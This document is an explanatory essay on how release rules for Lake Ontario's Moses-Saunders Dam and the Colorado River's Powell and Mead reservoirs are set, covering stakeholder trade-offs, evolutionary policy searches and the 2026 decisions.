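The Moses-Saunders Dam stands on the St. Lawrence River near Massena, New York, and Cornwall, Ontario. It controls how fast the lake drains towards Montreal and the Atlantic. The International Joint Commission (IJC), which Canada and the United States set up under the Boundary Waters Treaty of 1909, approved the dam in 1952 and makes the rules for its releases. The International Lake Ontario–St. Lawrence River Board applies those rules week by week. (President Trump issued an executive order in 2026 to rename the lake "Lake America", according to Great Lakes Now's *All Eyes on Lake Ontario* (2026).)

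The present rule, Plan 2014, took effect in January 2017. It is a written formula with a set of limits. Its designers tuned the formula by trial and error and tested it in simulation. Researchers later applied evolutionary policy search to the same formula, but neither group used RL that learns step by step.

### Who wants which water level

Most of the lake's water comes from the upper Great Lakes through Lake Erie. The level usually rises in spring and summer, with snowmelt and runoff, and falls in autumn as more water evaporates.

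In a wet spring, people with homes on the lake want the dam to release more water, while those downstream want it to release less because the Ottawa River, which joins the St. Lawrence near Montreal, may be in flood at the same time. Ships need deep water and currents slow enough to steer in. The power companies earn more when the lake is high and the flow is strong. Boaters want enough water in the marinas, and towns need their water intakes to stay submerged. For some Indigenous communities, the wild rice that grows in the shallows is a spiritual and cultural staple.

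Meadow marsh, which grows along the edge of the lake, depends on water levels that flood parts of the shore in some growing seasons and expose them in others. Steady water levels are bad for the marsh but good for houses built on the same strip of shore, just above the usual waterline.

The size of the lake makes the dispute worse, because a release that gives lakeside owners very little relief can make a large difference to people downstream. The lake covers about 19,000 square kilometres, so releasing an extra 1,000 cubic metres per second for a week lowers it by only about 3 centimetres. The river is much narrower and its level responds quickly. One October the board planned to raise the outflow by up to 500 cubic metres per second for 36 hours so that people on Lake St. Louis, a widening of the river near Montreal, could get their boats out (IJC's *International Lake Ontario-St. Lawrence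 River Board to Increase Lake Ontario Outflows*). This would have lowered Lake Ontario by about 3 millimetres.

### From Plan 1958-D to Plan 2014

The first plans for the dam, including Plan 1958-D, aimed to keep shipping costs low and power production high while giving shoreline owners reasonable protection, but they included no goals for the marshes.

Plan 1958-D took effect in 1963, and a long period of low water followed. To provide enough water for ships and other users, the board began to deviate from the plan at its own discretion. This practice, known as Plan 1958-DD ("1958-D with deviations"), lasted until Plan 2014 replaced it in 2017. Because the old policy combined a formula with the board members' judgement, it is hard to say exactly what people lost in the change.

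The replacement took 16 years of study and cost more than $20 million. When both governments approved it in December 2016, WRVO's *16 years in the making* (2016) called the decision a huge victory for environmental groups and for boaters on the river and the eastern lake. The plan's supporters expected more northern pike, muskrats and marsh birds, and slightly more hydropower.

The IJC also expected the plan to raise costs for shoreline owners. In 2014 it announced that the plan would reduce damage from extreme water levels "to nearly the same extent" as the old one. WRVO reported at the time that, according to the IJC, the cost of maintaining shoreline defences would rise by about 13 per cent, although it would still be lower than on a lake without regulation.

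### How the release rule works

The plan divides the year into 48 periods of about a week and sets one release for each. Semmendinger and Steinschneider (2024), in *Influence of Subseasonal-to-Annual Water Supply Forecasts on Many-Objective Water System Robustness*, set out the calculation. It begins with the flow that would have left the lake if the dam were not there:

natural release = 555.823 × (lake level − adjustment − 69.474)^1.5

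The level is in metres and the release in cubic metres per second. The adjustment corrects for slow movements of the Earth's crust. On May 22, 2026, the lake stood at 75.37 metres (IJC's *Plan 2014* page). Without the crustal correction, the formula gives about 7,960 cubic metres per second. The board's target for the following week was 8,010 (IJC's *Lake Ontario Outflow Changes* (2026)), so the dam was releasing roughly what the natural river would have carried.

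A forecast then moves the release up or down. The plan predicts the average supply of water over the next 12 months, S, mainly from the average over the previous 12. If S is above the historical average, the release becomes

natural release + C₁ × [(S − average) / (maximum − average)]^P₁

where the average and maximum come from the records of 1900 to 2000. The fraction in brackets is 0 in an average year and 1 when the forecast equals the wettest supply on record. C₁ is larger when the forecast is confidently wet. In a dry year the formula subtracts a similar term with its own constants, C₂ and P₂, and if the lake falls below a certain level it subtracts a further amount.

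The formula starts from the natural outflow, which lets the lake rise and fall more than it did under the old plan. This benefits marshes, pike and muskrats, although the formula has no term for them.

The release is also subject to limits, which are constraints in the sense used for the Conowingo Dam. One keeps the flow low while ice is forming, because a strong current could cause an ice jam. Another keeps the current safe for ships. The M limit maintains a minimum level on Lake St. Louis, mainly for shipping, as Hometown TV12 reported during a drought. The F limit caps the outflow during floods. If the formula gives a release outside these limits, the most restrictive limit applies. The board began applying the F limit on April 16, 2026, when heavy rain was filling the lake and the Ottawa River was already above flood level in places (IJC's *Water Levels Continue to Rise in the Lake Ontario-St.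 Lawrence River Basin* (2026)). By mid-May, it had returned to the formula. The formula sets the release in ordinary weeks, but the limits largely determine whose shore gets the water in a flood.

Finally, criterion H14 lets the board set aside the calculation and choose the release itself when the lake is above an extreme high level or below an extreme low level, each defined for every period of the year. In the drought of spring 2021 the lake fell below the low level, and the board cut releases from May 29 to July 16. That October it began to release the water it had held back, exceeding the plan by 200 cubic metres per second for about eight weeks (Quinte News (2021)). By the arithmetic above, the extra releases were equivalent to about 5 centimetres of lake level.

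The board may also make minor changes without an emergency. It did so three times in autumn 2024, which together changed the lake's level by half a centimetre (IJC's *Lake Ontario-St. Lawrence River Water Levels Update* (2024)).

### No worse off than without the dam

In most of the cases so far, modellers chose the definition of harm, but here a treaty sets part of it. According to the IJC's *Plan Evaluation and Ranking*, a fact sheet from June 2026, the 1909 treaty requires the commission to protect each country's use of the water for drinking and sanitation, navigation, power and irrigation. The commission must also make sure that the project harms none of the interests it affects. All of them, including shoreline communities on both sides of the dam, must be no worse off than if the dam had never been built.

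The choice of baseline determines who counts as harmed. Suppose a very wet spring would put 60 centimetres of water in a lakeside house without the dam, 20 under the old plan and 30 under the new one. The owner compares the new plan with the old and sees 10 centimetres more water. The treaty's test compares the new plan with having no dam, so it counts the owner as 30 centimetres better off. Likewise, shoreline defences cost 13 per cent more under the new plan than under Plan 1958-DD, but less than they would if nobody regulated the lake.

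Both views have some merit. The treaty's baseline stops each generation of owners from treating the most protective plan so far as a permanent right. But nobody has seen Lake Ontario without the dam since the 1950s, and a family that bought its house in 1990 knew only the levels under Plan 1958-DD. Levels without the dam can only be calculated, and an angry owner has little reason to trust the calculation. The test also has to specify a time period, because the same house can be better off over a century and worse off in one spring.

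The IJC names ecosystem health as the main exception to the no-harm rule, because nobody took it into account in the 1950s and the project has damaged it. The ecosystem therefore suffered the clearest loss against the treaty's baseline, yet it was the one interest without protection. The IJC's 2016 Order of Approval, issued with the agreement of both governments, made restoring the ecosystem a central aim, particularly in the coastal wetlands.

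Even so, every plan must give shoreline owners a minimum level of protection, while protecting the marshes is an objective that a later plan could pursue more or less strongly. The two governments make the final decision on whether a plan complies with the treaty.

### The floods of 2017 and 2019

A few months after Plan 2014 took effect, the Great Lakes received a record amount of water, and Lake Ontario had its worst flood on record up to that point. A higher flood followed in 2019.

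Many owners blamed Plan 2014. In August 2017, when the lake had begun to fall, the board reduced the outflow, which angered some owners again (Buffalo Toronto Public Media, *IJC lowers outflows from Lake Ontario, angering some property owners*, 2017). Two years later, newly appointed commissioners toured the flooded shore and said the plan would not change soon (Buffalo Toronto Public Media, *New IJC members say 'Plan 2014' isn't changing soon, flooding to continue*, 2019). Several shoreline groups sued the IJC, alleging that the plan had caused the record water levels. The commission replied that no plan could have prevented those levels, according to Ontario Out of Doors.

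The board's review of 2017 supports the commission. According to Cornwall Seaway News, the review found that releases were largely determined by ice, dangerous currents in the shipping channel, and flooding all spring on both the lake above the dam and the river below it. The board would have faced the same conditions under the old plan, and the outflows would have been "very similar".

Shoreline owners had reason to be sceptical because the board was judging its own conduct, but its explanation fits the way the rule works. When the limits determine the release, the formula that distinguishes Plan 2014 has little influence. A short burst of extra flow could not have made up the difference either, because lowering the lake by 30 centimetres would require an additional 1,000 cubic metres per second for more than nine weeks. During one high-water episode, the board was already releasing 10,000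 cubic metres per second. Officials told Quinte News that releasing more would lower the lake by only inches while making the river unsafe for ships or stopping them altogether.

That last argument involves both physics and a judgement about shipping. A lakeside owner could answer that a few inches are worth a few weeks without ships. The board moved in this direction in autumn 2019, when it released more water than the plan prescribed and decided to continue even after the lake fell below the H14 trigger (WSKG's *Lake Ontario Outflows To Remain Above Plan 2014 Guidelines* (2019)).

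The dispute over the floods merged the question of whether Plan 2014 caused the record levels with the question of whether it moves some harm from marshes to houses over the long run. The evidence suggests that the plan's share in the record levels was small, at least in 2017. But the plan does move some harm to houses over the long run, as the IJC said before it took effect, so an owner who was wrong about the cause of the flood could still have a fair objection to the plan.

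The US Congress's audit office, GAO, also examined the plan. It interviewed 14 people with different interests in the water, too few to represent everyone affected. GAO judged the process broadly consistent with good practice in making decisions under risk, but recorded concerns about the plan and about how the IJC communicated. It made three recommendations, including a better communication plan and a fuller strategy for assessing and adjusting the rules, and the IJC agreed to them.

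### A search through 4,034 policies

If trial and error produced the plan's constants, a systematic search might find better ones. Semmendinger and Steinschneider tried such a search with the Great Lakes–St. Lawrence River Adaptive Management (GLAM) Committee, the group of government and outside specialists that evaluates the plan for the IJC. They also wanted to know how much a better forecast would help.

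They used Borg, an evolutionary search program like those in the Conowingo studies, to adjust 13 numbers in the release formula, including the constants above and the thresholds for wet and dry conditions. Borg tested each policy on the water supplies of 1900 to 2020. The researchers kept the formula's structure so that people who knew Plan 2014 could follow the results, and they kept the limits because some reflect legal requirements. Keeping the limits was sensible, but it ruled out any policy that would reduce harm around the lake by flooding Montreal a little more or stopping ships for longer.

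The search ran twice for each forecast length (1, 3, 6 and 12 months), once with the skill of the present forecasting method and once with perfect foresight. The eight searches produced 4,034 policies, and none beat Plan 2014 on all six objectives.

The researchers then asked decision-makers which losses would make a plan unrealistic. The answers drew on the treaty, the 2016 Order and discussions with board members.

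| Objective | Measure | Largest loss allowed, compared with Plan 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Homes on the lake | Number flooded | None |
| Homes downstream | Number flooded | None |
| Shipping | Cost | None |
| Hydropower | Value of the power | 0.5% |
| Wetlands | Area of meadow marsh | 5% |
| Recreational boating | Cost | 20% |

The thresholds were meant only as a first filter, but they plainly rank the parties. Shipping can lose nothing, while boaters can lose a fifth. The marshes can lose a twentieth, although restoring them is a central aim of the Order. Hydropower can lose 0.5 per cent, which would return the value of the power to its level under Plan 1958-DD, before Plan 2014 raised it. The treaty protects homeowners only from being worse off than they would be without the dam, but under the thresholds no plan may leave them worse off than the present one does.

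Only 257 policies passed, of which 205 used a 12-month forecast, 25 a 6-month forecast, 23 a 3-month forecast and 4 a 1-month forecast. At the present level of forecast skill, the 1-month and 3-month forecasts together produced just one acceptable policy.

The researchers picked four of the 257 policies for a harder test, one for each combination of a 6- or 12-month forecast with present or perfect skill. On their partners' advice, they chose policies that gave lakeside homes the largest gains without heavy losses for anyone else, particularly boaters. They simulated each policy over 660 centuries: the historical one, 500 generated from the statistics of 1900 to 2000, and 159 based on climate projections for the middle of this century. A policy's robustness was the share of these centuries in which it met all six thresholds.

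The policy with an ordinary 12-month forecast passed in 536 futures, or about 80 per cent. Most of its failures involved only one objective, usually the marsh. The policy with a perfect 12-month forecast passed in only 267, or about 40 per cent, and also failed mostly on the marsh. The two 6-month policies passed in 11 and 12 per cent of futures. The 6-month policy with an ordinary forecast failed to protect downstream homes in about four out of five futures.

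Perfect knowledge of the coming year surprisingly made a policy less reliable. The researchers' explanation is that such a policy lowers the lake well before a flood. A lower lake has a lower natural outflow, so the formula releases less just as the extra water arrives, and the lake can refill before the flood peaks. On the historical record, the search could avoid this by fitting the constants to the particular floods of the past century, but those constants worked less well on floods outside that record. Ordinary forecasts prevented such a close fit because they were wrong in a different way before each flood.

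The thresholds compare a policy with Plan 2014 in the same future, so even in a disastrously wet century a policy passes if it floods no more homes than Plan 2014 would. An 80 per cent robustness score therefore means that, by the standards in the table, the new policy is an acceptable replacement for Plan 2014 in 80 per cent of futures, not that people are safe in them.

The results show that protecting lakeside homes would tend to harm marshes and, less often, downstream homes. The most robust policy missed the marsh threshold in about 80 futures, the threshold for downstream homes in about 40, and the threshold for lakeside homes in only about a dozen. The marsh failures were more common in dry centuries.

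Semmendinger and Steinschneider write that one of the largest hurdles in setting up the problem was "disagreement around appropriate system objectives". The disagreement remained even though they had the present rule, 121 years of records, a treaty and an advisory committee to work from. They suggest working with the people affected on better objectives and thresholds, and trying release formulas with a different mathematical form.

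### The review of 2020 to 2026

The IJC had planned to review Plan 2014 within 15 years of its start. After the floods it brought the review forward, and the GLAM Committee began it in February 2020 (IJC's *Phase 1*). The first phase, which ended in November 2021, gave the board better information for choosing releases when criterion H14 allows it to. According to the phase's summary, the board would still have "only a modest ability to influence water levels" (IJC's *GLAM Expedited Review of Plan 2014*).

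The second phase examined the rule, including the formula, the limits and the H14 triggers. Its overriding goal, according to the IJC's *Phase 2 Overview* (2026), was to moderate extreme levels and reduce their effects on everyone in the system. That goal is narrower than deciding how to share the lake in general, and it reflects the floods that prompted it.

The committee first had to decide what to count. Earlier studies counted a building as flooded when water reached its first floor. The IJC's *Performance Indicators* explains that owners had learned in the recent floods that they could lose road access or the use of a septic tank before then, so the new measure also counts water at the foundation. This captures some harm that the old measure missed, and the change came from owners' experience rather than from a better algorithm. The shipping indicators include lost cargo and outflows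 above 10,400 cubic metres per second. For the ecosystem, the committee measured marsh area, pike spawning grounds, nesting pairs of least bitterns (a small heron) and the condition of muskrat lodges, among other things.

It added wild rice after listening sessions with Indigenous communities. The IJC's *Phase 2 Strategy* (2026) also describes an advisory group of 18 volunteers from shoreline towns, businesses, farms, environmental groups, local governments and an Indigenous community.

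An indicator can affect which plan is chosen only if it is used early enough. The full computer model simulates 60 years week by week on a detailed map, and a single plan can take several days to run. The committee therefore screened thousands of changes with 13 simplified indicators and ran the full model only on the most promising. Wild rice is not among those 13 indicators, only in the larger set used with the full model. A change that greatly helped wild rice but was otherwise unremarkable could have been dropped before anyone measured its effect on the rice.

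The committee and the board agreed on five questions for ranking the changes:

1. Is the plan consistent with the 1909 treaty?
2. Is it consistent with the 2016 Order?
3. Are its trade-offs more desirable than those of Plan 2014?
4. Does it work at least as well as Plan 2014 across a wide range of water supplies?
5. Could its rules be simpler?

The first question works as a constraint. The second was looser in practice, because a plan could break individual criteria of the Order if it served the same overall objectives. Under the fifth, which is unusual and rather wise, the simpler of two plans with similar results ranked higher, because complicated rules are harder to run and harder for the public to understand.

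Most of the dispute is over the third question, and the IJC acknowledges that the answer is a matter of judgement. The committee generally dropped a plan if its losses far exceeded its gains. But marsh and dry basements have no common unit, just as smoky days and timber dollars had none in the Deschutes study.

The committee reported in 2026 that some changes offered modest benefits, but none significantly improved conditions for one interest or region without making them much worse for others. Bevacqua adds in *Lake Ontario-St. Lawrence River Review Nearing End* that some would marginally reduce flooding in certain areas, but none would eliminate it, because rainfall, inflows and wind have far more effect than the dam.

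This agrees with the search by Semmendinger and Steinschneider, though the two are not fully independent, because Semmendinger and Steinschneider worked with the committee and adapted its models. Both suggest that Plan 2014 lies on the Pareto front or very near it, so a new formula probably could not do much better for everybody. But many other policies also lie on the front, including some that are better for houses and worse for marshes, and the finding does not justify choosing the present balance over those.

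That decision now belongs to the board, which must invite public comment before it recommends any change. It had apparently not published a recommendation by early December 2026. After the board makes a recommendation, the IJC will hold its own consultation and decide. Any change to the conditions of the 2016 Order would need the agreement of both governments.

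## The Colorado River: thousands of computed policies and no agreement

If the review of Plan 2014 produces no new rule for Lake Ontario, the old one stays in force. On the Colorado River, the main operating rules expired in 2026, so the US government had to write new ones whether or not the people affected agreed.

The Colorado River supplies water to about 40 million people and nearly 5.5 million acres of farmland in seven US states and north-western Mexico. Two reservoirs hold most of its stored water. Lake Powell, behind Glen Canyon Dam, releases water through the Grand Canyon to Lake Mead, behind Hoover Dam near Las Vegas. Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming form the Upper Basin. Arizona, California and Nevada form the Lower Basin and take their share from Lake Mead and the river below it.

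*The Colorado River Basin Post-2026 Operations Exploration Tool* (Smith and Bonham, 2025) summarises the expiring rules, which dated from 2007. One part set Powell's yearly release from the levels of the two lakes. Another reduced the Lower Basin's normal supply of 7.5 million acre-feet (maf) a year in steps as Mead fell. (An acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot, about 1,233 cubic metres.) The cut was 0.333 maf when Mead was below 1,075 feet above sea level, 0.417 below 1,050 feet and 0.5 below 1,025 feet. Even the largest cut took nothing from California; it took 0.48 maf from Arizona and 0.02 from Nevada.

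Later agreements reduced water use further, but the lakes kept falling. In August 2026, after the lowest snowpack since records began in the 1930s, they held a combined 12.5 million acre-feet, according to the Department of the Interior's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026), the formal record of the government's decision. That is about a quarter of their capacity.

The Bureau of Reclamation, the Interior Department agency that runs both dams, had to decide how much water Powell would release each year and how much to cut deliveries from Mead. It also considered rules for storing conserved water and for using smaller reservoirs above Powell. Reclamation tested written rules in simulation, and evolutionary policy search supplied examples of good ones. None of this work used reinforcement learning (RL).

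### What each party counts as harm

The Colorado River Compact of 1922 allots each basin 7.5 million acre-feet (maf) of water a year, and a 1944 treaty guarantees Mexico another 1.5 maf. These allotments total 16.5 maf a year, but the river's natural flow averaged only 12.1 maf a year from 2016 to 2025. Someone must receive less than their allotment, and the parties disagree about who has already lost water.

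For the Lower Basin, harm means receiving less water than its cities and farms rely on. Its states want the Upper Basin to share the cuts. The Upper Basin states say they cannot draw on the two big reservoirs, so a winter with little snow reduces their supply even when no rule requires a cut, according to KSL's *The first lawsuit has been filed over feds' new plan*. From 2020 to 2024 the Lower Basin used 49 per cent of the system's water and the Upper Basin 29 per cent. The rest went to Mexico or evaporated.

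As with the no-worse-off test on Lake Ontario, whether a cut looks fair depends largely on the baseline. The Upper Basin uses far less than the 7.5 maf the Compact gives it, so by that baseline it is already short. If the baseline is present use, a mandatory cut that applies only to the Lower Basin looks one-sided.

The basin's 30 federally recognised tribes also hold water rights, but some still have no agreed quantity. A rule that divides all the water among present users could make those rights harder to honour later. Tribes also want to be able to store and exchange water they conserve.

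Mexico's deliveries depend on separate talks under the treaty. Reclamation still needed a figure for its simulations, so it assumed that Mexico would bear a sixth of any cut, and it used the same assumptions for every plan. That was probably unavoidable, but it means readers can learn little from the comparison between plans about what Mexico would accept.

Electricity customers lose when the lakes fall too low to drive the turbines. Low water in Lake Powell also harms fish in the Grand Canyon, because the dam then draws warmer water from nearer the surface, and non-native fish can pass through the dam and breed downstream. In August 2026 the US Fish and Wildlife Service concluded that the government's plan was likely to harm two protected species, the humpback chub and the razorback sucker, but unlikely to threaten their survival.

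### A simulator open to the public

Reclamation's long-term planning model is the Colorado River Simulation System (CRSS), which runs on software called RiverWare. CRSS takes starting lake levels, a sequence of river flows and a set of operating rules, and calculates the resulting levels, releases and deliveries month by month.

Smith and Bonham's team rebuilt this model so that people could change the rules. A user first chose one of eight ways to cut deliveries to the Lower Basin. The eight options combined three choices: whether the cut depended on the level of Lake Mead or on the combined storage of Mead and Powell, whether it changed in steps or continuously, and whether it included an adjustment for the river's flow.

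Reclamation can raise Lake Mead by releasing more water from Lake Powell. If cuts depend only on Mead's level, such a release can postpone a cut even though the system holds no more water than before. Basing cuts on the reservoirs' combined storage prevents this.

The user then chose one of seven ways to set Powell's release, some stepped and some continuous, with optional adjustments for the river's flow or the balance between the two lakes. Seven times eight gives 56 combinations. Each had dozens of settings, such as the level at which cuts begin and the size of the largest cut, so the number of possible policies was practically unlimited.

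To find good policies, the team connected RiverWare to Borg, the evolutionary search program that Semmendinger and Steinschneider used on Lake Ontario. Borg generated values for the settings, and RiverWare simulated the river under them. The team ran 40 of these optimisations at once on cloud computers and repeated the work with different sets of objectives and random starting points.

Borg was used to fill the public web tool with policies before users arrived, not to choose the government's plan. Users could compare their own ideas with these policies, which also provided what Smith and Bonham call "cover" for anonymous runs. Presumably a state could test a concession without its rivals being able to tell it apart from the computed policies.

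The web tool was open from December 2023 to March 2026. Anyone could register, design a policy, run it on the Bureau of Reclamation's model and examine the results on more than 100 performance measures. Users entered more than 500 strategies, according to the bureau's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026), the environmental impact statement that federal law requires before a decision of this kind. The developers say environmental groups, the National Park Service and the Fish and Wildlife Service used the tool to prepare their contributions to the official process. They name no state, though states may have made some of the anonymous runs.

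The tool calculated the total cut to the Lower Basin but not how individual users would share it. This simplification was reasonable for a study of lake levels, which depend mostly on the total. But a farmer in Arizona and a city in California can agree on the total and still disagree about whose water should be cut. The tool also left out voluntary conservation and the operation of other reservoirs, which the Upper Basin could offer in place of mandatory cuts.

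### Choosing what counts as acceptable

Nobody knows how much water the river will carry in the 2030s, so the tool simulated each policy under many possible futures without assigning probabilities to them, an approach called decision making under deep uncertainty. Users decided for themselves what counted as acceptable, whereas on Lake Ontario one set of six thresholds determined every policy's robustness.

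To see how much this choice matters, suppose the model runs two policies through 100 futures. The early-cuts policy reduces deliveries while the lakes are still fairly full, and the late-cuts policy waits.

| | Early cuts | Late cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Futures in which Powell never falls below 3,500 feet | 85 | 60 |
| Futures in which the average cut stays below 1 maf | 40 | 75 |
| Futures that meet both conditions | 40 | 60 |

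A power company that looks only at the lake level prefers early cuts, and an irrigation district that looks only at deliveries prefers late ones. If the wettest futures are the best on both measures, as assumed in the last row, a user who requires both conditions would choose late cuts, even though they let Powell fall too low in 40 futures.

The strictness of a condition can also affect which policy a stakeholder prefers. If the power company accepted one month in twenty below 3,500 feet, the late-cuts policy might pass in 84 futures instead of 60, and the company would have little reason to prefer early cuts.

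Letting users set these conditions is better than having modellers choose them out of view. A group can see which requirement makes a rival's plan fail and whether a small concession would make it pass. However, the tool can produce a different ranking for each definition of "acceptable", and it doesn't settle whose definition should count.

### From the web tool to the official alternatives

The final EIS compares six alternatives. Reclamation writes that insights from the web tool "were used to inform alternatives", but does not trace any of the six to a particular run when describing them. The most plausible link is through the environmental groups, which used the tool to develop their input. A proposal from a consortium of conservation organisations shaped the Maximum Operational Flexibility alternative. There is a weaker possible link to the Enhanced Coordination alternative, which drew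 on ideas from tribes and federal agencies, because two of the agencies that contributed to the EIS had used the tool.

One alternative, No Action, is required by law. It roughly restores pre-2007 practice, with cuts of at most 0.6 maf, rather than continuing the recent rules. The table shows the other five alternatives. The cuts include Mexico's assumed share, and the last column covers futures in which the river averages less than 10 maf a year.

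| Alternative | Origin | Largest cut (maf a year) | Months with Powell above 3,500 feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | Conservation groups' proposal | 4.0 | 87% |
| Enhanced Coordination | Ideas from tribes, federal agencies and others | 3.0 | 72% |
| Preferred, as modelled | Reclamation, with ideas from states and tribes | 3.6 | 62% |
| Supply Driven | Talks with the seven states in 2025 | 2.1 | 35% |
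| Basic Coordination | Designed to need no new agreements | 1.48 | 20% |

The Bureau of Reclamation points out that only the top three alternatives keep Lake Powell above 3,500 feet more than half of the time. If the threshold were 70 per cent of the time, the Bureau's preferred plan would fail and two others would pass. At 80 per cent only the conservation groups' alternative would pass, and at 90 per cent none would.

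The plans rank differently for Lake Mead. In the same dry futures, the preferred plan keeps Mead above 975 feet in 51 per cent of months, Maximum Operational Flexibility in 44 per cent and Enhanced Coordination in 41 per cent. One likely reason is that the two alternatives that are better for Powell hold back water there that never reaches Mead. The best plan for protecting the reservoirs therefore depends on which reservoir is meant.

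Enhanced Coordination is the easiest to work through by hand. When the two lakes are 60 per cent full, cuts begin at 1.3 maf, about what the river loses each year to evaporation and other causes at and below Mead. They rise in a straight line to 3.0 maf when the lakes are 30 per cent full, so the cut at 45 per cent would be 2.15 maf. With the lakes about a quarter full, as in August 2026, this formula would call for the maximum cut immediately.

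### How dry the future might be

Reclamation sorted its futures into four groups by the river's average flow from 2027 to 2036. In the wettest group shown, with 12 to 13 million acre-feet a year, the main difference is between No Action and the other alternatives. The alternatives that change current practice all do fairly well, so someone who expects such flows has little reason to accept the larger cuts.

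The next group, with 11 to 12 maf, includes flows like those of the driest decade on record. The preferred plan looks better here than in any other group. It protects the two lakes nearly as well as the most protective alternatives, with average cuts similar to those of the Supply Driven alternative.

With 10 to 11 maf, the alternatives differ more clearly. Supply Driven and Basic Coordination release more water from Lake Powell, which falls below 3,500 feet much more often. The preferred plan now lies between Supply Driven and Enhanced Coordination. In the driest group, it avoids emergency shortages at Mead only by making large planned cuts.

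Planned and emergency cuts are different kinds of harm. If Mead approaches 895 feet, the level called dead pool, very little water can leave the lake, and users downstream face sudden large losses. No Action plans only small cuts but often produces these emergencies, so it would be a serious mistake to find it attractive based on planned cuts alone.

Reclamation did not assign probabilities to the four groups, but anyone choosing a plan has to decide how much weight to give each one. The evidence favours giving the dry groups considerable weight. The ten-year average flow fell from 12.8 maf for 2014 to 2023 to 12.1 maf for 2016 to 2025, and the record low snowpack of 2026 came after that. Still, an Arizona farmer cannot tell from a lower recent average whether it is worth giving up water next year to prevent a worse shortage in 2034.

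### The talks fail

The two groups of states submitted separate proposals in March 2024 and revised them over the following winter. Reclamation ran preliminary simulations of both and concluded that neither was an appropriate basis for operating the two lakes together.

In the summer of 2025, all seven states seriously considered a simpler idea, which became the Supply Driven alternative. Lake Powell would release 65 per cent of the river's average natural flow over the previous three years, measured at Lees Ferry, just below the dam. If the average flow were 12 million acre-feet (maf), the release would be 7.8 maf; if it were 10 maf, the release would be 6.5 maf. This would divide the risk of drought between the basins, whereas the long-standing federal objective of releasing at least 8.23 maf whatever the weather leaves more of that risk with the Upper Basin.

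The formula is simple, but it shifts the dispute to the percentage, 65. At a flow of 12 maf, one percentage point equals 120,000 acre-feet a year, or 40 per cent of Nevada's normal share. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) page lists a separate appendix to the final EIS on what happens when the percentage changes. The states did not reach full agreement, and by early 2026 they were discussing other ideas.

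The Bureau of Reclamation published a draft in January 2026 without naming a preferred alternative, to leave room for a deal. The Secretary of the Interior brought the seven governors together several times. In May the two groups of states again submitted separate proposals, and the Lower Basin's covered only the period to 2028. Consensus on long-term operations "did not materialize", according to Reclamation's *Future Colorado River Operations* (2026).

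A shared model and a free choice of objectives were clearly not enough to produce an agreement. The web tool may still have helped by removing some arguments about facts, but the talks took place during an exceptional drought, and the parties also disagreed about what the law requires, which no simulation could resolve.

### A framework without a division of the cuts

On August 21, 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the Record of Decision. It adopts a framework for 2027 to 2036 that sets outer limits instead of one operating rule. Cuts to the Lower Basin may reach 3.0 million acre-feet (maf) a year, and Powell's yearly release may range from 5.0 to 12.0 maf. Upper Basin contributions are voluntary and capped at 0.2 maf a year. More detailed guidelines, normally lasting two years, will set operations within these limits.

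The Department of the Interior expressly declined to adopt the shortage volumes that Reclamation had assumed in its simulations, or the way those simulations divided them among users. The department will give priority to any division the states agree on, and if they do not agree, the Secretary will apportion the cuts under existing law.

The EIS still had to make an assumption about existing law, so it used a priority system, in which the holders of older rights generally lose water last. California does well under this system because much of Arizona's water has low priority. The table compares the Lower Basin states' proposal for the first two years with the modelled priority system, in maf a year.

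| | Normal supply | Cut of 1.25, states' proposal | Cut of 1.25, by priority | Cut of 3.0, by priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 2.80 | 0.76 | 1.16 | 1.86 |
| California | 4.40 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Nevada | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

The middle two columns have the same total, so the two divisions would affect the lakes in much the same way. California's share differs by 440,000 acre-feet a year between them, and Arizona would lose about 27 per cent of its normal supply under one and 41 per cent under the other. The web tool could not show its users these differences.

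Leaving the division open avoids imposing a ten-year rule based on uncertain forecasts and gives the states another chance to agree. In *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations*, the Department of the Interior defended the proposal as a balance between "flexibility and predictability". But a range from no cut to 3.0 maf is not very predictable for a city or an irrigation district.

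### Keeping Lake Powell above 3,490 feet

Glen Canyon Dam can generate electricity only while Lake Powell is above 3,490 feet. Below that level, water can leave only through the river outlet works, which are pipes lower in the dam. They can carry less water, and Reclamation is unsure how reliably they would work if they had to carry the whole flow for a long time. If they failed, the dam might be unable to deliver enough water downstream.

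The government therefore keeps a margin. The framework aims to protect 3,500 feet, and the first guidelines initially aim for 3,510. The Department of the Interior's *Colorado River Guidelines for Coordinated Operations of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) set out how this works for 2027 and 2028:

1. In August, Reclamation projects Powell's level on October 1.
2. If that level is at least 3,565 feet, it simulates a release of 8.23 maf, then 8.0, then 7.5, and picks the first that keeps the lake above 3,510 feet all year.
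3. If the level is between 3,540 and 3,565 feet, it tries 8.0, 7.5 and 7.0 maf.
4. If the level is below 3,540 feet, it tries 7.0 maf. If even that is too much, it waits until April to settle the year's release, which it expects to be between 6.0 and 7.0 maf.

In every range, Reclamation can reduce the release month by month to as little as 6.0 maf. It can also move water into Powell from Flaming Gorge and two other upstream reservoirs. In late August 2026 the lake was a little more than 9 feet above the 3,510-foot target, which put it in the lowest range.

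The elevation therefore works almost as a constraint. Reclamation chooses the largest release on its list that protects the lake, without weighing an extra foot of water in Powell against the loss to a farm below Mead. The protection is not absolute, because a release below 6.0 maf requires consultation with the states, and releases below 5.0 maf are not anticipated under the framework. In a dry enough decade the lake would still fall below the protected elevation, as it did under the preferred plan in 38 per cent of months in the driest modelled futures.

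The threshold protects the supply of people who buy the dam's electricity, prevents damage to the government's dam, and keeps releases colder, which is better for native fish. The Lower Basin also benefits in the long run, because its water has to pass through the dam, but in the short run it bears much of the burden. If Powell releases 7.0 maf instead of 8.23, Mead receives 1.23 maf less that year, almost exactly the planned cut to the Lower Basin states. At 6.0 maf, the loss to Mead is much larger than the cut, so Mead would tend to fall even though its users were taking less.

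The Upper Basin bears the burden when the water comes from its own reservoirs. In spring 2026 the government planned to send up to 1.0 million acre-feet (maf) down from Flaming Gorge and cut Powell's release by about 1.5 maf. The guidelines do not fix the ratio between these two sources, but any state that "believes there is inequity" between them may request consultation. This condition is unusual for an operating rule because it depends on a state's opinion about fairness rather than a measurement.

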